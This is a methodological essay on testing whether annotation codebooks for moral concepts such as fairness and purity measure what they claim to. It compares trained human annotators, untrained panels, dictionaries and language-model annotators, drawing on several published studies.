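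Researchers rarely have the guidelines they need for this comparison. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of text collections labeled for negation, which found that a third had no guidelines and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones.

The closest large-scale evidence comes from automated tools. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, scored 810 manifestos from 324 parties in 29 countries. The manifestos were in English, Spanish, German and Dutch, and the main comparison used English translations where necessary. All six tools claim to measure the moral foundations:

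| Tool | How it scores a text |
|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) | Counts words from a list of 295 that experts chose |
| MFD2 | Counts words from a list of 2,103 that extends the first |
| Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) | Weights words by how often a crowd highlighted them for each foundation |
| Distributed Dictionary Representation (DDR) | Compares the text's meaning with that of a few key words |
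| Contextual Concept Representation (CCR) | Compares the text's meaning with questionnaire items and short descriptions of violations |
| MoralBERT | Applies a language model trained on labeled social media posts |

Across manifestos, the tools' scores for the same foundation were mostly close to uncorrelated. The clear exception was MFD and its successor, which share much of their vocabulary. Two related codebooks would also produce this kind of agreement.

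The choice of tool also changed a substantive finding, even though the tools were all named after the same theory. Stecker and Hopp repeated an earlier study of party ideology on the 92 manifestos for which they had expert ratings of the parties. More traditional and nationalist parties appeared to use less fairness language when measured with the first two dictionaries, but more when measured with CCR. The crowd-built dictionary mostly showed no relationship.

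These results show that measures based on the same theory can disagree, but the results probably exaggerate how far two human teams would differ. The tools work in very different ways, and some suit manifestos badly. DDR, for instance, scored the different foundations so similarly that it barely distinguished them. People can also use context that a word count ignores. Stecker and Hopp found that CCR came closest to human coders' labels for "traditional morality" in the same manifestos, which is some reason to prefer it, though this comparison covers only one category.

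### The same annotators after a delay

The original annotators can also label some posts again several weeks later. The team should randomly assign half of the annotators to use the codebook and half to work from memory. The posts should include some where the cue is present but the moral concept doesn't apply, and some where the concept applies but the cue is missing.

Annotators who understand fairness should give mostly the same labels with or without the codebook. If they had only learned a cue, annotators with the codebook would still apply it, but those without it might drift back toward the untrained panel's answers. People can remember a simple rule for months, though, so consistent labels are weak evidence that they understand the concept. Inconsistent labels are a clearer sign of a problem, because the published label might have been different on another day.

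Researchers rarely report such repeats. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found 56 papers that did, more than half of them about machine translation and one about abusive language. Fifteen gave too little information to work out how long the annotators had waited. In most of the others, annotators repeated the items in the same session, when they may have remembered their first answers.

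Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own test, in which 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all of these items. On average, the crowdworkers repeated their own label 74.2 percent of the time, only slightly more often than two different people agreed (66.7 percent). For offensive language, the figures were 74.4 and 68.3 percent.

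Abercrombie and colleagues suggest reading agreement between annotators together with each annotator's consistency over time. If annotators are consistent over time but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views. If they are also inconsistent over time, the item may be ambiguous or the work careless. High agreement and high consistency suggest a straightforward task and good labels. This last inference fails for a trained team, because annotators who have all memorized a poor rule would also score high on both. The experiment didn't support the scheme either, since researchers' judgments of whether an item was subjective, ambiguous or straightforward had no significant relationship with either measure.

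Annotators may also change their labels because they have learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for manipulation techniques in dialogues written by AI. Each labeled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was only 0.442 (alpha). The experts among them named more techniques per text the second time, 2.29 instead of 2.06, while the others named slightly fewer.

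Markiewicz and colleagues take the annotators' fuller answers in the last round as a sign of growing competence, which is plausible, especially for the experts. But the researchers had no correct labels to compare with, so some of the changes could be drift or noise. The annotators apparently weren't converging on a common rule, since alpha between them rose only from 0.319 to 0.327.

A result from Estonian looks more like convergence, but the choice of texts probably explains some of it. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for how subjective they were. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more than either person's new scores correlated with their own old ones. The annotators may have learned a shared convention. However, the researchers had chosen many of these texts because the original scores were far apart. Such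 scores tend to contain unusually large errors, so the second scores would probably have been closer together anyway. A team should pick posts for relabeling regardless of how much annotators disagreed about them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) has a good way to separate real change from inconsistency. Participants made the same six choices between kidney patients twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that people wouldn't recognize a repeated case. If answers differ more between sessions than within one, people have probably changed their minds and not just wavered. A labeling project could do the same by hiding repeats among new posts and changing names and other irrelevant details.

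### Annotators' reasons

Annotators can also write a sentence about which part of the post led to their label. Someone who understands fairness might write that the coach is favoring a relative, while someone who has learned only the cue might leave the post unmarked because "nobody gets less than anybody else". People who have never seen the codebook can then judge whether each reason supports its label. They should find the first reason convincing and the second irrelevant.

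Trained annotators may also learn which explanations sound right, and people often make up reasons after deciding, so it helps to edit a post and see whether the label changes. For example, the team could remove the comparison from the post about the underpaid sister, leaving "My sister trained all three new hires, and this is how they thank her." If annotators who marked the original leave the edited version unmarked, they were probably relying on the comparison, whatever reason they gave. The edit has to preserve the complaint, and the team can check this by showing both versions to untrained readers.

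*VariErr NLI* (2024) used annotators' explanations to separate mistakes from legitimate differences in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explained their labels, then judged whether their own and other people's explanations supported the labels. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed the labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 once they used the other annotators' judgments.

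The first increase is good evidence that some of the disagreement came from slips. The second is harder to interpret because, of 153 rejected labels for "does neither", other annotators rejected 92 that the original annotator had not. They could have spotted real mistakes or overruled a defensible reading. On a moral labeling project where all the annotators had learned the same cue, they would reject even a good reason for ignoring it, so the judges should include people without the training.

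Even experts find it hard to say why an item is disputed. When two researchers sorted Abercrombie and colleagues' items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. A team should therefore treat reasons as clues to investigate rather than simply count them.

### Predicting an outside outcome

If the labels capture a moral concept, they should help predict outcomes that the theory links to that concept. A team could ask whether people whose posts it labeled as fairness later support a campaign for equal pay. It should also test how well an untrained panel's labels and a simple count of the codebook's cue predict that support. Labels that follow the concept should predict it better than the count does, including for posts where the labels and the cue disagree. If the count predicts support just as well, the trained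 annotators have probably added little to it.

The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary is built from 36,011 passages that 510 members of the American public marked in the highlighting task described earlier. It gives each of its 3,270 words a score for each foundation. If annotators looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care score is 0.8.

The developers tested the new dictionary on new articles against the two older ones, which rely much more on experts' choice of words. Its scores explained only 2.9 percent of the variation in how often people shared 1,607 articles on Facebook, but the older dictionaries explained even less, at 0.8 and 0.7 percent. The crowd may not account for all of the improvement, because the new dictionary is also longer and gives words graded scores, while the older ones only record whether a word is on the list.

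Another of the developers' tests shows why researchers should state the expected result in advance. The crowd-built dictionary's care scores correlated with the topic of killing in articles at 0.36, and the original dictionary's harm scores at 0.37. For wounding, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.40. The developers count the 0.28 in the crowd-built dictionary's favor because wounding is less serious than killing. That argument is reasonable, but someone who expected a better dictionary to detect harm more reliably would draw the opposite conclusion.

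The ranking of the expert and crowd-built dictionaries also reverses when the outcome changes. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) tested several tools against human labels of moral foundations in tweets. The original expert dictionary got 55 percent right and the crowd-built one 26 percent. Crowd judgments may be better at predicting what readers share, and expert word lists better at reproducing trained annotators' labels, perhaps because the experts and the annotators look for the same words.

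This comparison needs caution, however, because the crowd-built dictionary comes from news articles, not tweets. MoralBERT also scored 26.3 percent, even though its training data included labeled tweets, so the way Cheng and colleagues turned scores into a single label may have put both tools at a disadvantage.

Successful prediction does not show that the labels capture the right concept. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (2025) applied the same crowd method to a rival theory that explains morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Its dictionary outperformed the earlier ones, including the crowd-built dictionary of moral foundations, in most of ten tests. Several different sets of categories can probably pick up much of the same moral language, so this result is not enough reason to abandon the moral foundations.

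Large datasets can also contain meaningless correlations. Earlier research had found that tweets with more moral-emotional words, such as "kill" and "compassion", got more retweets. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) compared those words with an absurd alternative, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. Tweets with more of these letters got more retweets in four of six datasets. In five of the six, the letters predicted retweets better than the moral-emotional words did.

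Moral language may still affect retweets. Cheng and colleagues found a significant relationship between the two in seven of nine datasets when a language model identified the moral language. But a team that reports that its labels predict retweets should also test a few predictors that cannot affect retweeting, because a significant relationship is too easy to find.

Teams also have a lot of freedom in choosing what to predict. Harvey and colleagues describe a project whose annotators labeled people's emotions at particular moments in videos. Its leaders judged the labels by whether a model trained on them could tell if someone was generally sad, which is a different question. A team should register its outcome, its analysis and the expected direction before looking at the results. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* reports a replication of the retweet research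 that was pre-registered in this way.

### What a dataset paper should publish

Most of these tests require information that dataset papers often leave out. Eight of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had checked by hand whether some labels seemed right, but they did not document or publish what they found. Reporting is somewhat better for language model benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, and 53.4 percent offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

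For an outsider to run the tests in this section on a moral dataset, its authors should publish:

- The frozen codebook, its earlier versions, and all training material, including practice posts and their answers.
- The posts themselves, or a legal way to obtain them, with whatever context the annotators saw.
- Every annotator's original label for every post, with an anonymous identifier, the date and the training group, as well as any label that changed after discussion.
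- Labels for a common set of posts from untrained people and from people who had only the codebook.
- A list of posts on which the codebook's cues and the concept come apart, how the team chose them, and the results for those posts alone.
- Repeat labels, the time between the two rounds, and whether annotators had the codebook open.
- A sample of annotators' reasons, including reasons for labels that the team later overruled.
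- Any outside outcome the team tried to predict, when it chose that outcome, and the result, even if the prediction failed.

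## Using language models as annotators with a codebook

Testing a codebook on people requires new annotators for each version, because people can't forget rules they have already learned. A language model keeps no memory between runs, so researchers can test different codebooks on the same model in a single day. Models also label text cheaply, and many projects now use them in place of some or all of their human annotators.

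### From codebook to prompt

Researchers include the codebook in a prompt, the text a model receives along with each post. They compare the model's labels with labels from people, look at the conflicts, reword the prompt and run it again. This process replaces calibration rounds.

Much like a new team, a model has only the written guidelines to work from, so its mistakes can reveal what the codebook leaves out. *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs* (2024) adapted a codebook its researchers had written for people and found that it omitted things they all took for granted, because human annotators also learn from discussions and spoken instructions. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (2023) points out that a model can expose such gaps while the team is still writing the codebook.

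But revising the prompt can also add the human team's conventions. Suppose the model labels prayers for other people's safety as purity, which the team had agreed not to do. Adding a sentence about prayers to the prompt will raise the model's agreement with the team, but it won't make the labels a better measure of purity. Researchers should also report agreement on posts they didn't use to revise the prompt, because they chose the wording that best reproduced the human labels on the posts they did use.

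### Three kinds of agreement

A model's agreement with itself is the weakest evidence of label quality. Researchers often set a model to choose the most probable next word every time, so repeated runs give nearly identical labels whether the labels are good or bad. If they add some randomness, the runs differ a little but still share the model's tendencies.

Under the variance model from earlier, averaging 20 runs of one language model improves validity much less than averaging 20 people, because every run repeats the same habits. Suppose 0.50 of the variance in the language model's ratings comes from the construct, 0.10 from the codebook's rule, 0.35 from the model's own habits and 0.05 from randomness. Two runs would correlate at 0.95, and averaging 20 runs would raise validity only from 0.71 to 0.72. Twenty people with the same variance shares but independent habits would correlate at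 just 0.60, yet their average would have a validity of 0.90.

Agreement between models shows that a label doesn't depend on which model the team chose. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for AI systems, three models from different companies sorted 607 responses into four classes. They were unanimous on 91.1 percent, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.781. The paper warns that this agreement does not make the models independent or rule out correlated errors. Models learn from much of the same text, and if all three take a sarcastic line like "But sure, we're a family here" as sincere, they will agree on the wrong label.

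Agreement with trained humans shows that a model can extend a team's labels to a larger corpus. Teams often treat their annotators' majority label, which Harvey and colleagues call a "silver label", as a substitute for the truth. A model that matches silver labels perfectly reproduces the team's mistakes, such as missing the complaint about the coach's nephew.

### Models compared with untrained people

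Demanding that a model agree with people more than people agree with each other makes little sense, so Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared model-human agreement with agreement among people. They took one yes-or-no category from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models and three people labeled the texts using the same codebooks, which the researchers had reconstructed from the published articles with a language model's help.

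The three human annotators were the researchers, all doctoral students. They had no training or practice round, and they never discussed or reconciled their labels, because discussion could have given them shared interpretations that the models lacked. The table's average alphas exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.

| | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
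| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The texts that divided people also tended to divide the models. In the first group of studies, models matched a person's label on about 89 percent of texts when the other two people agreed with each other, but on 66 percent when they disagreed. The researchers also recruited outside specialists for two of the topics, who agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on the texts that divided the models least and 60 percent of the time on the texts that divided them most.

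Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human annotators on quality alone, which is reasonable for annotators who have only read a codebook. Leaving out training made the comparison fair but also lowered the human standard, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. A model could pass this test and still do much worse than annotators who have learned that the purity label covers a vandalized grave. Moral rhetoric was also the only explicitly moral category of the 14, and human annotators reached an alpha of 0.46 on it.

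The researchers then rewrote the codebook for a study of how officials discuss an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the human annotators on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The three annotators had written the new codebook themselves, so part of the gain could come from having worked it out together. But several models that had only the codebook's text reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with them, so the written rules probably account for much of the gain. The new labels also agreed with the original study's annotations about as well as with one another, which is some evidence that the agreement did not come only from a private understanding among the three annotators.

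Some texts stay ambiguous under any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting such texts both ways and reporting the range. In the earlier example of 200 posts, they would report that 15 to 30 percent express fairness, a range that a default answer for doubtful posts would hide. For a large corpus, they use disagreement between models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, and correct the estimate with a random sample that people check.

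### How much definitions help

Becker and colleagues gave several language models different prompts for finding moralizations in their German corpus. Detailed instructions made more difference than adding a few labeled examples or asking for explanations.

Research on political categories indicates more precisely what a codebook adds. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four small open models classify what one political actor did to another. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested models on three other collections, and the table shows their results for Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The scores are F1, but the two papers average it differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

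| Task | Source | Category names only | With codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political events | He, Brandt and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | Mishra and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Sentences from party manifestos | Mishra and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Protests in the United States | Mishra and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The codebook helped most with political events, where its rules make distinctions that can't be guessed from the category names. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. Short definitions alone raised the score to 0.57, and examples and rules for confusing cases produced the rest of the gain. The codebook helped less with the protest reports, where a model can mostly work from category names such as "rally" and "march".

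Moral categories probably vary in the same way. "Care" is close to its everyday meaning, while "purity" and "authority" are technical terms, so definitions should help more with those two. A model's everyday understanding of the category name is also most likely to interfere with those two.

### Following the definition or the name

A model can score well without applying a codebook's definitions, because a label's name alone usually leads to the same answer. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) describe two projects that define protest differently. One includes rallies in support of a person or cause, and the other excludes them. A model that relies on the word "protest" would label these rallies the same way under both definitions. It could also ignore whether a codebook defines fairness as equal treatment or as reward for merit.

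Halterman and Keith designed tests to separate the two influences:

- **Neutral names.** They replaced each category name with a placeholder such as "LABEL_1" and kept the definition.
- **Swapped names.** They attached each name to a different category's definition.
- **An arbitrary exclusion.** They added a note that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to documents. The label should change only when both additions are present.

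Two small models did worse with neutral or swapped category names and performed poorly on the exclusion test. Halterman and Keith read one of these models' outputs and found that it had labeled a call for education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category.

Mishra and colleagues repeated the swap ten times with 1,000 documents per collection. Mistral 7B followed the new definitions for 11 percent of protest reports and kept the original label for 56 percent. For manifesto sentences, the figures were 3 and 30 percent. In a smaller test, the much larger Llama model kept the original label for 45 to 57 percent of texts and followed the new definitions for at most a quarter.

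They also trained two models further on human labels. This raised agreement with the original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points across all six combinations of model and collection, but reliably increased adherence to the swapped definitions in only one, by 2 points. Training a model on a team's labels can therefore make it agree much more with the team without making it any more responsive to the codebook.

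Labeled examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Mishra and colleagues used software to find the labeled texts most similar to each new text and add them to the prompt, which greatly improved scores on the manifestos and the reports of violence. But giving each new text the most common label among those examples, without a language model, produced 74 to 93 percent of Mistral's improvement.

The swap test is harsh, because a reader who sees "protest" defined as sending aid could reasonably suspect a typing error, and people were not given the same task in any of these studies. In the version by He, Brandt and colleagues, the prompt also still contained some of the original names. Their other test is more worrying, because it only reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook, which should not affect the labels. Even so, 21.2 percent of labels changed. Accuracy hardly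 moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own.

The models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may follow definitions much better. A moral labeling project can check its own model with more realistic changes to the codebook. The team could run the model with and without an exception for people who lawfully report a relative to the police. The label should change for the post about Dana and others like it, and stay the same elsewhere. The team could also rename "purity" to "Category 4" and keep the definition the same. If many labels change, the name was influencing them.

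### Making model judges agree on principles

AI companies write principles for how their models should behave and use other models to judge whether answers comply. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judge models from different companies the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models. The judges assessed answers to requests that forced a choice between two values. Each pair of judges agreed about 70 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

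Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the principles, which the researchers think shows where the rules need clearer definitions or more examples. Some judges may also be stricter than others. In *SpecEval* (2025), GPT-4.1 tended to give the lowest scores and Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest, almost regardless of whose principles they were applying.

One request was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. OpenAI could add a rule to the Model Spec permitting or forbidding such stories, and either rule would probably increase agreement among the judges. Because the Model Spec is OpenAI's own policy, the rule would settle whether the answer complies with it, but not whether writing the story is wrong.

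He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five open models judge real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The paper borrows two methods from law for reducing such disagreement.

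Their first method was to tell every judge how to read a rule, such as narrowly or broadly. This generally reduced disagreement on the five rules they tested, without changing the rules' wording. But a narrow reading of "harm" might cover only physical injury, while a broad one includes damage to someone's reputation. Either instruction can make the judges agree, yet some answers would pass under one and fail under the other. Choosing between them is a moral decision, and agreement among the judges is not a reason to prefer either.

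In the second method, the researchers rewrote the rules. They prompted one model with 12 legal reading strategies and had another model revise each rule until the 12 verdicts converged. The table reports disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and rises as they split more evenly.

| Original rule, shortened | Disagreement | Revised rule, shortened | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
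| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

The first revision replaces a requirement to oppose cruelty, such as torture, with a ban on approving of it. (The paper's discussion reverses the order of these rules, but its list of rules puts the requirement first.) This change probably explains most of the drop. An answer about a pasta recipe would break the original rule, read literally, because it doesn't oppose torture, though it clearly doesn't approve of torture either. The new rule is easier to apply because almost every ordinary answer satisfies it. It also implicitly allows a model to describe cruelty without condemning it, and people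 could reasonably disagree about whether a model should.

Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the selected revisions. But He, Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that a rule still matches its writers' intent. The 12 readers were the same model given different instructions, so the low entropy scores show that its verdicts had become less sensitive to those instructions, not that independent judges agreed. The rewriting established a convention, which a company can legitimately adopt as policy, but it should do so because it prefers the new rule, not because the entropy fell.

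### Measuring the effect of each rule

The best argument for model annotators is that researchers can publish the entire prompt, and others can rerun it or change one sentence, which they can't do with two months of training meetings. If the team uses an open model and names the exact version, outsiders can repeat the labeling years later.

Using language models as annotators makes it practical to measure the effect of each rule in a codebook. For a fairness codebook with six rules, a team could test the full codebook, six versions that each omit one rule, and a plain question with no codebook. With 500 posts and three models from different developers, these eight conditions produce 12,000 labels. Human annotation would require eight separate groups of three people and 100 hours of work, even at 30 seconds per label.

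The posts should include 100 on which the codebook's cue and the moral concept come apart, with a panel of untrained people to supply comparison labels for them. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Codebook version | Kappa between models | Posts marked as fairness | Match with panel on the 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full codebook | 0.80 | 24% | 60% |
| Without the explanation of favoritism | 0.70 | 20% | 45% |
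| Without "leave doubtful posts unmarked" | 0.68 | 31% | 60% |
| Without "mark fairness if somebody gets less" | 0.72 | 22% | 80% |
| Without the exclusion of hashtags | 0.80 | 24% | 60% |

Three of these rules raise kappa by similar amounts, but for different reasons. The explanation of favoritism also brings the labels closer to what the panel recognizes as unfairness, so it probably conveys the concept. The default for doubtful posts lowers the share of posts marked as fairness but doesn't change how well the labels match the panel's judgments, as expected of a pure convention. The cue about getting less raises agreement but makes the labels capture the concept less well, so the team should drop or rewrite it. The hashtag rule has no effect on these posts.

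Omitting a rule also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it, and even reordering a codebook can change many labels. The team should therefore run the full codebook several times with its entries shuffled, and only trust effects clearly larger than the differences between those runs. Omitting one rule at a time can also miss the effect of rules that duplicate each other, since the model can still apply the remaining one. Testing different combinations of rules would reveal this, but would require more labels.

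A rule may also affect people and models differently. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified their codebook, human agreement more than doubled, but two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions. The experiment is therefore best used to find the few rules that matter most, which the team can then test on people by comparing a new group that gets the rule with one that doesn't.
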